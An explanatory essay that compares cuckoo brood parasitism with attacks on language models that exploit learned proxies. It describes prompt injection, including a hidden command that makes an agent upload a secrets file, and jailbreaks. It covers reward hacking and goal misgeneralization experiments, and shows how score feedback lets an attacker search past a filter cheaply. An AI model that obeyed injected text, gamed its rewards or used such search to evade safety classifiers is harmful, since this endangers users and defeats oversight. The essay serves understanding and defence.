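# How attackers exploit the proxy goals that trained models learn, and what host–parasite arms races show about defending against it

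## Cuckoos, language models and the cues they respond to

A reed warbler with a cuckoo chick in its nest feeds the chick for about five weeks, by which time the chick is several times the warbler's size. The cuckoo is a brood parasite, an animal that gets another animal to raise its young, and the warbler is its host. About 1 per cent of bird species breed only in this way (Folk, 2025, *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds*), and some fish, bees and wasps do the same. The warbler gains nothing from the work, because the chick is unrelated to it and has already thrown the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

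Natural selection favoured warblers that raised their own young. But warblers cannot check parentage directly, so they evolved to sit on the eggs in their nest and feed the chicks that beg there. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, credit the biologist Niko Tinbergen with distinguishing what triggers a behaviour from what made selection favour it. Begging triggers feeding, and selection favoured feeding because the chicks that begged were nearly always the warbler's own. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, reports that cuckoos parasitise 6 per cent of reed warbler nests in Britain, so the response still serves the warbler well in most nests.

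Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fail in a similar way. Training rewards a model for behaviour that tracks what its developers want, and the model may come to depend on something that merely accompanied what they wanted. A cue is a feature of the input that a system's behaviour depends on. An attacker who can produce the cue can steer the model, for example with a sentence, hidden in a web page, that reads like a request from the model's user. Brood parasites and their hosts have competed over such cues for a very long time, and biologists have measured much of this contest, including which defences work and what drawbacks they have for the host.

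### The life cycle of the common cuckoo

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) lives across Europe and Asia. Each female tends to favour one host species, usually a small songbird, and lays about eight eggs in a season. According to Davies, she comes to the nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying its own clutch, removes one host egg, lays her own in its place and leaves. The visit lasts less than ten seconds. Birds that raise their own young take between 20 and 100 minutes to lay an egg, according to a summary from the British Ornithologists' Union (BOU).

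Biologists long thought that cuckoos lay quickly to avoid being noticed, and reed warblers do reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo at the nest. But *Fatal mobbing and attack of the common cuckoo by its warbler hosts* (2022) draws on field videos in which the hosts are close by and attack hard, and the cuckoo forces her way onto the nest and lays anyway. Laying quickly presumably also reduces the number of blows she takes.

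The cuckoo's egg needs about a day less in the nest than the host's eggs do. According to Folk, this is because a female cuckoo lays only every second day and keeps each egg warm inside her body for the extra day, which gives the embryo a head start. The cuckoo therefore usually hatches first. While still naked and blind, it lifts the host's eggs onto its back one at a time and pushes them over the rim, along with any chicks that have hatched. Preston (2026) notes in *These animal mothers expect other species to raise their young* that the host parents do not step in, even when they are at the nest. Davies reports that the chick starts when it is a few hours old. In *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks*, Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009), who studied a larger host in Hungary, the great reed warbler, report that it starts two days after hatching on average and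 that the urge is typically gone by day five.

A mother cuckoo could empty the nest in one visit, but Anderson and colleagues suggest that she leaves this job to her hatchling because hosts typically abandon a clutch that has shrunk to a single foreign egg. The host's own eggs help keep the host incubating, so the cuckoo needs them in place until its chick hatches. Clearing the nest temporarily slows the chick's growth. The researchers emptied 17 parasitised nests and left 21 others for the chick to clear. Chicks spared the work were about 2.4 grams heavier on days three to five and 4.8 grams heavier on days six to eight, but the difference had gone by the time they left the nest.

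From then on the chick has all the food to itself. Anderson and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the chicks that had done their own evicting:

mass in grams = 87.66 / (1 + e^(−0.35 × (t − 8.20))), where t is the chick's age in days.

The curve starts below 5 grams at hatching, passes half its upper limit after eight days and reaches 85 grams at day 18, about when the chick leaves the nest. The chick's open mouth and begging call prompt the hosts to bring all the food for this growth. The hosts feed the chick for about 20 days in the nest and two weeks outside it, and Davies gives its final weight as up to six times the host's.

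A reed warbler's clutch averages four eggs. The female cuckoo removes one and her chick removes the other three, so a host that accepts the cuckoo's egg raises none of its own young from that nest. Parasitism rates vary widely by place. Cuckoos parasitised 6 per cent of reed warbler nests in Britain, but between 41 and 68 per cent of great reed warbler nests each year at the Hungarian sites, a rate that Anderson and colleagues call unusually high.

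### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers use a training procedure that changes the weights whenever the output is wrong, rather than writing the model's behaviour down as rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, two of which shape most of what the model does.

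In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter it. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. This error is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous number of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any text the way similar texts continue. Given a question, it may give an answer, or it may add more questions, as an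 exam paper would.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score reflects which answers people prefer in reinforcement learning from human feedback. An automatic check supplies it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for instance by testing whether a mathematical result is correct or a program passes its tests.

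All of these signals are measurable stand-ins for what developers want. A person rating answers rewards the one that seems more helpful, and code earns reward by passing tests. Developers also use post-training to teach refusal, by showing the model harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. Any feature that those requests happened to share could become the cue the model uses. Such a cue is a learned proxy, which means it was associated with the intended goal in training but is not the same as that goal.

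Developers then build the model into a larger system. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A model with tools such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent reads much more text from strangers than a simple chatbot does, and it can do more damage if it acts on text it should have ignored.

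Many systems also include safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block the ones they classify as harmful. In 2026, Anthropic described the cybersecurity classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5. They sort requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as making ransomware, two grades of work that both attackers and defenders do, and benign uses such as debugging. Anthropic also trains the model to behave safely, restricts who can access some capabilities, and monitors use afterwards.

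### Role tags

A model in use receives text from several sources: the instructions of the company that runs the application, the user's messages, the pages an agent has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, stress that all of it reaches the model as one continuous stream of tokens. The model therefore can't use how a text arrived to help judge who sent it, as a person can with a letter from the boss or a leaflet on the doormat.

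Developers address this with role tags, markers in the stream that show where each party's text begins and ends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model's own output has the assistant role, and whatever a program returns, such as a web page or a search result, has the tool role. A system message overrides a developer's instruction, which overrides a user's. Tool output and text that a user quotes have no authority unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an order, the model should treat the order as part of the page's content and not obey it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 revision of the document,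 and none of the changes they describe concerns this ranking.

The application sets the tags, and neither a user nor the owner of a web page can normally write them, so the tag is a good cue to rely on. This cue has two weaknesses. First, a tag shows only which role the application assigned to the text, not who wrote it. OpenAI, for example, lets developers send the model assistant messages that the model never wrote. Second, nothing outside the model enforces the ranking as it reads, so the model has to learn from training that the tags determine who is speaking. In ordinary conversations, a user's text carries the user tag and also sounds like a user, so a model could learn to rely on either cue.

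### Attacks and errors

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a model refuses to help a user with ransomware and the user rewords the request until the model complies, the user has jailbroken it.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it came from someone with authority. For example, an agent summarising a web page might obey an order hidden in the page and send its user's passwords to a stranger. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Some attacks are both, and Ye and colleagues classify any chat message that works by imitating a more privileged role as prompt injection, even when the user wrote it.

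The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets, hid a fake user command in the page, and counted a success whenever the agent uploaded the file. Over 100 attacks, the rate was between 0 and 2 per cent for every model except the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which reached 26 per cent. The rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. This was a real improvement against the attacks in that benchmark, but it does not show how the model would do against somebody who studies it and keeps trying. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers routinely reached a 100 per cent success rate against models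 with near-perfect benchmark scores.

A defence can reject something genuine (a false positive), as when a classifier blocks a programmer who wants help with an ordinary bug, or accept something harmful (a false negative), as when it lets through a request for ransomware. Anthropic chose to block some requests that it would rather allow, as a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. Birds can make both mistakes at once. By Davies's figures, a reed warbler that tries to get rid of a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, throwing out its own and keeping the cuckoo's.

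We can therefore ask of both the warbler's nest and the model's stream of text who can produce the cue that the system responds to, and what the system can do about it. Any chick in the nest that can gape and call can produce the cue for feeding. Anyone who can write can produce text that sounds like a user, although only the application can produce a role tag. The system might require a closer match before it accepts anything, but a warbler that does this will sometimes throw out its own eggs. It might also come to depend on a cue that is harder to copy, or add a further check after the first.

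## What a learned proxy is, and what it takes to exploit one

A system can do well in every training situation while relying on a learned proxy instead of the intended goal, which is what its designers wanted it to pursue or respond to. The gap is the set of inputs on which the proxy and the intended goal disagree. Attackers exploit the proxy by deliberately producing inputs in the gap to get behaviour that benefits them. Nobody designed the reed warbler, so its "intended goal" is shorthand for what selection favoured, raising its own young. A begging cuckoo chick is an input in the warbler's gap. The cuckoo has no plan, but selection has much the same effect as planning, because it has favoured cuckoos whose eggs and chicks hosts accept.

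Machine-learning researchers call the best-studied version of this problem goal misgeneralization, and two groups defined it in 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it for reinforcement learning, where an agent is any program that chooses actions in an environment. The intended objective, R, is the reward function used in training, which gives a number for each combination of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the environment changes and the agent earns little reward under R but still acts capably, in a way that would earn a lot under some other reward function R′, called the behavioural objective. Throughout training, the behaviour that would have earned reward under R′ also earned it under R, so nobody could have told from the agent's rewards which of the two it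 had learned to pursue.

For this to happen, training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new places. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail there. There also has to be some R′ that correlates with R in training and diverges from it later. Langosco and colleagues think most realistic problems meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on which objective is easier to learn under the training procedure. They expect that to be a proxy that uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives reward more often.

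In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. On their definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it could do the intended task with a little extra tuning but instead does another task that also fitted its behaviour in training. In one of their examples, they showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which the computer asks for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with asking for whatever is missing and with always asking something.

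### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to the end wall. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened in all ten training runs, each from a different random starting point.

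The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents go for the coin much more reliably, and a larger share helped more. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins did not completely ignore the coin. An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that could not see it would miss it, and found that their agents missed it less often.

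R′ could have been "move right" or "go to the end wall", since both fit the behaviour. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent had been trained using an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and a coin made no significant difference to them. So the actor and critic had learned different proxies in the same training run, and someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

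In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

### Experiments since 2022

These agents were small networks playing simple games. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a close equivalent on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, each turned into a question with four options and the right answer always listed as option A. Only right answers were rewarded, but a model could get the reward either by solving the problem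 or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 82 to 31 per cent (guessing would give 25), and its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 per cent.

Several models could still do the mathematics. In 66 per cent of the test questions, Qwen2.5-3B selected a wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the right answer, according to a second language model used as a judge. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same training. Size evidently explains only part of this difference, because Llama 3.1-8B did not keep its accuracy, though it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that did.

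The habit also spread to questions unrelated to mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question, but it shows how an attacker can use a learned proxy to choose a model's answer, in this case by setting the order of the options. Retraining the model for 200 more steps on shuffled questions only partly helped. Two of its three runs still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on a small test of other school and college subjects.

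*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests how often training must separate a proxy from the intended goal before a system learns the intended goal. In three maze games with a simulated mouse, the experiments varied the share of levels where an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly by the intended goal, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third.

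They also prove that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a proxy-following agent. With rewards scaled so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average reward is therefore at most α below the best possible, where α is the share of distinguishing levels. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, the proxy-following agent is within that margin, so training can end with it.

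The proposed remedy is to add an adversary that picks training levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent got. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on exactly the distinguishing levels, so the adversary picks more of them. In a game where the mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner of the maze, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be distinguishing ones, while every version of this method worked at 1 per cent. The most advanced version worked at every nonzero share tested, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is seldom available outside a simple game. When the same method had to estimate that figure, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

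It is harder to predict which proxy a system will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and most with a second target after the first. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and a preference learned in the first stage often persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature an agent favours presumably depends on details of the images and the network, so it is risky to guess a system's proxy from the task alone.

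### Failures with other causes

A badly written reward can produce similar behaviour. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained on that score that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The agent had learned exactly what the score rewarded, so the designers needed a better score. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the agent earned little of it when the coin was moved. We can therefore tell the two failures apart by checking whether the agent still earns a high reward in the new situation, as it did in the lagoon.

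Researchers use the term "reward hacking" loosely. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) applies it to strategies that score highly without being what developers intended, and reports that more capable models do this in more sophisticated ways. Mishra and colleagues use the term in their title, although all their rewards were correct. A learned proxy can also become part of a badly written reward. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where good answers tend to be long because they are informative. The reward model may learn to score answers by length, and that proxy then becomes part of the chatbot's reward.

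It is easier to recognise that an agent has lost its competence than that it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When its view was turned upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. When the expert was replaced by a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully round the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though the penalties were among its inputs. An agent that did nothing would have scored about 0 or 1, far better than this one. Exploiting a proxy this way requires a competent agent, just as a cuckoo needs a warbler that is good at feeding chicks.

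The usual ways of making a system more capable can also worsen the effects of a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of the world and a biased internal measure of reward. Improving the model makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong thing. The two failures don't always need separate fixes, though. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction between them as a description of behaviour, but argues that a component that rejects unreachable targets reduces both.

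Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can give the wrong label after changes too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers rely on faint patterns that do predict the label in ordinary pictures, but that a tiny change can reverse. Langosco and colleagues mention this work as a sign of how hard it is, outside reinforcement learning, to tell whether a system's competence or its goal has failed. A proxy is a cue that can diverge from the intended goal, and it need not be fragile in this way. "Move right" is a proxy in CoinRun, but changing a few pixels does not turn right into left. Fragile features have been hard to remove. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one of the best defences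 of the time still left a classifier with 43 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 74 per cent on untouched pictures.

### Whether "goal" says more than "cue"

It is natural to describe the CoinRun agent as having a goal, but we could also say only that its behaviour depends on a cue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter sense of "goal", which is an objective represented inside a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on it. The paper calls only such systems optimizers. Training might produce an optimizer whose internal objective matches the reward on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn the objective of reaching red things.

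Hubinger and colleagues use the term proxy alignment for a system that optimises a proxy for the reward, and illustrate it with a cleaning robot. In side-effect alignment, the robot aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This cleans the floors as a side effect, until the robot gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. In instrumental alignment, the robot aims to collect dust, and it cleans the floor as a means to that end until it discovers the soil in a plant pot. Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to be common because they save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that it should avoid stubbing its toe, whereas pain makes that reasoning unnecessary.

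Behaviour alone cannot establish a goal in this demanding sense. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we could call keeping water in a bottle the objective of a bottle cap, but nothing inside the cap searches for anything. Shah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring no inner representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose an intermediate test, based on whether the pursuit of some goal explains a path better than a fixed rule linking observations to actions. They tried it on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. They concede that the calculation soon becomes unworkable in larger environments.

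The best evidence that "goal" adds something comes from the mazes of Brown and Young. They gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent's choices followed the difference in scores:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This could easily have failed, because an agent with a jumble of reactions might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores could describe. But an agent can have orderly preferences without any inner search. Brown and Young's model, which predicts the preferences from an agent's training history, values each object by adding the attraction of its shape to the attraction of its colour. A set of cues with different weights therefore accounts for most of what looks like a goal.

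An attacker doesn't need to know whether a system pursues a proxy as a goal or has a fixed reaction to it, as long as the behaviour depends on something the attacker can produce. The distinction matters more for the damage, because a system that can find new routes to a false goal will do more of the attacker's work than one with a fixed reaction.

### Attackers and changes of environment

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random when they moved it. A change of environment isn't aimed at a system's weaknesses, so the harm it does depends on how often the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior in the new environment. An attacker searches for inputs where they do, and may need only one that works.

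Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, draw this distinction for measures in general. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who accepts whatever has an M above some threshold. In the regressional form of the law, M is G plus random noise, so a high M is partly luck. In the extremal form, selecting for high M leads into a region where M and G are no longer related as before. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher alters students' test scores without improving their learning. In the adversarial form, someone else with different goals breaks the relationship for their own benefit.

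Their simplest model of the adversarial form shows how an attacker can use the regulator's filter for their own ends. The regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X raises the measure without contributing to that goal. The attacker, who knows this, selects for M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is what the attacker wants. Suppose X and G_A vary around zero. Their product is large when both are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so the attacker's selection alone yields a useless mixture of high and low G_A. The regulator then accepts the cases with a high M_R, which tend to have a high X. This removes most of the cases where both were negative, so those that remain mostly have a high G_A. A follow-up paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), lists input spoofing, the faking of what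 a system receives, among the ways one party can cause another's system to fail. Prompt injection fits that description.

Developers also get less warning of an attacker than of a drifting environment, which will show up in a sample of recent inputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that adversaries don't want to start manipulating a measure until testing is over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly cautions that its formulas for how quality changes as a model trains harder on a proxy may break down once a system actively manipulates the proxy.

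### The conditions for exploitation

The argument that a system is exploitable can be set out in five premises:

1. The system's behaviour depends on a cue.
2. On some inputs, the cue and the intended goal come apart.
3. An attacker can make such inputs.
4. The attacker can find them at a bearable cost.
5. Success is worth more to the attacker than the search costs.

All five have to hold, so a defence needs to defeat only one of them.

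On some tasks, a capable enough system can respond directly to what its designers wanted, without relying on a cue. A calculator that adds correctly responds to the sum itself. But a warbler cannot see parentage, and a model cannot see who wrote a text, so both have to rely on something they can detect. A system that can work out the right answer may still not act on it, as when some of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained worked out the right answer and then selected A.

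Even if the cue is only a proxy, it might never depart far enough from the intended goal to matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. Long tails make harm more likely, so some proxies may be safe under heavy use. This is less reassuring against an attacker, who chooses the input and can search for a discrepancy that occurs once in a billion cases. A limit on how large the discrepancy can get would help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar limit for their adversarial training. If the method works ideally, the agent's average shortfall is at most ε on any mix of levels, including one that an attacker chose. The proof assumes that designers can generate the distinguishing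 levels and score them correctly, which is realistic for a maze but much less so for everything that people might write to a chatbot.

The attacker may also be unable to make the inputs in the gap. A player of CoinRun cannot move the coin, and the owner of a web page cannot normally write a role tag. This seems to be the most promising place to break the argument, since a system can have a large gap and still be safe. But the system is protected only to the extent that it depends on the cue the attacker cannot control. If a model also responds to text that merely sounds like a user, the attacker can copy that style without writing the tag.

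There are usually far too many possible inputs for an attacker to try them all. How strong a defence this is depends on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose a filter judges messages by 20 yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations gets a harmful message through. If the filter only accepts or rejects, each failure rules out a single combination, so the attacker will need about 524,000 tries on average and may need to try every combination.

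Now suppose the filter also returns a score that goes up by one for each correct feature. The attacker submits any combination, notes the score, then changes the first feature and keeps the change only if the score rises. The first feature is now right, and repeating this for the rest takes about 20 tries in total. With 40 features, the blind search would face about 1.1 trillion combinations, while the guided one would take about 40 tries. Even if the score rises only when a whole block of five features is right, the original 20 features take at most 128 tries, because each of the four blocks has 32 combinations.

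This filter would also do very well in ordinary testing, because a developer who tried 10,000 random combinations would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the bad one. Real features interact, so a change that helps in one message may do nothing in another. Real searches will therefore usually fall between the blind and the guided case. Developers can move them closer to the blind case by withholding scores and limiting the number of tries. FAR.AI distinguishes attackers who have only general knowledge of a system, those who can also send it queries, and those who have its weights and code. It warns against relying on secrecy, because researchers have often broken systems with only general knowledge of them.

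Developers can search for the gap too, and they have better access than most attackers. In some small systems, they can find it by reading the model directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose rules form a decision tree, and shows how a person can spot a misgeneralized goal by looking at the tree, without designing a test for it. Large neural networks are much harder to read, and an attacker can succeed by finding a single serious weakness that the developer missed.

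Greater capability has not been enough to stop attackers from fooling AI systems. FAR.AI grants that it often helps, and that incompetence explains many current weaknesses. But by 2023 its researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program with an attack that took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train the program, and FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Models have become far more capable since then, yet human testers still routinely broke them in the 2025 work that Ye and colleagues cite.

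Finally, an attack can work and still cost more than it earns. Suppose each try against the invented filter costs one cent. The guided search then costs about 20 cents and the blind one up to $10,486. If getting the message through is worth $100, only the guided search is profitable. But copies of a program all have the same weakness, so an attacker can reuse a combination that works on one copy against all the others. With 1,000 targets worth $100 each, even the blind search is profitable. A developer can limit this by changing the filter often, because the attacker then has to pay for a new search each time.

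Defenders therefore don't need to close the gap completely if they can make exploiting it take more resources than the attacker would gain. By a similar standard, FAR.AI would count robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could always trick them into handing over 10 per cent more in a trade.

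## Copying a cue and exaggerating it

An attacker can copy a genuine cue or exaggerate it. In mimicry, the attacker copies the cue closely enough that the receiver, the animal or system that responds to it, mistakes the copy for the real thing. For example, a cuckoo may lay an egg that looks like a reed warbler's. Exaggerating a cue can create a supernormal stimulus, which draws a stronger response than the genuine cue does. Herring gulls, for instance, can prefer a dummy egg that is bigger than their own.

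A mimic succeeds because it resembles the genuine thing within the range of inputs that the receiver ordinarily meets. A supernormal stimulus lies outside that range, where neither selection nor training has tested the response. For example, selection could not have corrected a gull's response to an egg unlike any that gulls lay.

Even a good rule can produce a preference for giant eggs. Suppose a bird has to tell eggs from stones by length alone. Its eggs average 50 millimetres and the stones around its nest average 40. Both lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and eggs and stones are equally common. The best possible rule then uses these odds that an object of length x is an egg:

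log odds = (50 − 40) / 5² × (x − 45) = 0.4 × (x − 45)

The odds that an object is an egg rather than a stone are about 7 to 1 at 50 millimetres and about 22,000 to 1 at 70 millimetres, so a bird that follows the rule will favour the larger object. Yet only about one in 32,000 of its own eggs would be that long. The rule compares eggs with stones but doesn't check whether the object is a plausible egg.

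The bird could add such a check by refusing anything longer than 65 millimetres. This would stop the giant eggs but also make it reject about one in 740 of its own. A size limit doesn't help against a copy 50 millimetres long, because half of the bird's own eggs are longer. To catch the copy, the bird needs other information, such as a second cue that the copy lacks, or having seen who laid the egg. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than mimicry, but only for a receiver that checks for implausible inputs. A receiver that has never encountered such inputs has had no reason to develop the check.

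### Copies of eggs and odours

Davies reports that common cuckoos in Europe lay at least fifteen distinguishable types of egg, each resembling, more or less closely, the eggs of the host that its layer favours. Cuckoos seem to match their hosts' eggs about as closely as they must to avoid rejection. Most European hosts reject eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoos that use them lay reasonable copies. The dunnock, a small brown songbird, shows no such rejection. It lays plain turquoise eggs, while the cuckoos that specialise on it lay pale brown eggs with dense spots.

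Competition between cuckoos might also favour matching eggs. A second female visiting the same nest would benefit from removing the first one's egg, and a well-matched egg is harder to pick out. Davies considers this a weaker pressure than host rejection in Britain. At his study site, a second cuckoo visited 14 per cent of parasitised reed warbler nests, while the warblers themselves rejected badly matched model eggs at 69 per cent of nests. Competition between cuckoos may matter more in Australia, where researchers found no rejection of badly matched eggs, yet Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays eggs that very closely match its host's.

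Other parasites copy a smell. One is the Alcon blue (*Maculinea alcon*), a species of large blue butterfly that lays its eggs on gentians. According to *The Microbiome of the Maculinea-Myrmica Host-Parasite Interaction*, the caterpillars feed inside the flowers for two to three weeks, then drop to the ground and wait for foraging *Myrmica* ants to carry them to the nest. Worker ants feed them there for the next 11 months, or 23 if they develop slowly.

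Nash, Als and colleagues (2008), in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly*, compared the chemicals on the surface of Alcon blue caterpillars with those on two host ants, *Myrmica rubra* and *Myrmica ruginodis*. The closer the match, the more easily the caterpillars exploited a colony. The geographical pattern of these chemicals also indicated that the butterfly and *M. rubra* were in an arms race, each evolving in response to the other, but that the butterfly and *M. ruginodis* were not. National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* attributes the difference to how far the queens travel. Queens of *M. ruginodis* often mate with males from distant places without the butterfly, which dilutes any new resistance. At one or more sites without the butterfly, *M. rubra* smelled very different, and Nash suspects that these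 ants had escaped the parasite by changing their odour. But in a separate article, Nash (2008) warns that processes other than coevolution can also produce such geographical patterns.

An experiment on other caterpillars gives more direct evidence that odour causes the exploitation and isn't just correlated with it. In *Various Chemical Strategies to Deceive Ants in Three Arhopala Species*, Inui, Shimizu-kaya and colleagues (2015) studied caterpillars that live on trees guarded by ants. One species, *Arhopala dajagaka*, closely matched the ants' surface chemicals. When the researchers coated dummies with its chemicals, the ants tended both the dummies and the caterpillars. The dummies didn't move or sound like caterpillars, so the chemicals were enough to draw this response.

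Some mimics adjust the copy to the receiver. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos beg like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved them to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill, their calls changed over the following days until they closely resembled a young thornbill's, according to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*. The chicks might be keeping whichever calls bring food, a possibility that Davies raises for another cuckoo. This would resemble an attacker using a filter's scores to guide a search, since each feeding would indicate whether the last change helped.

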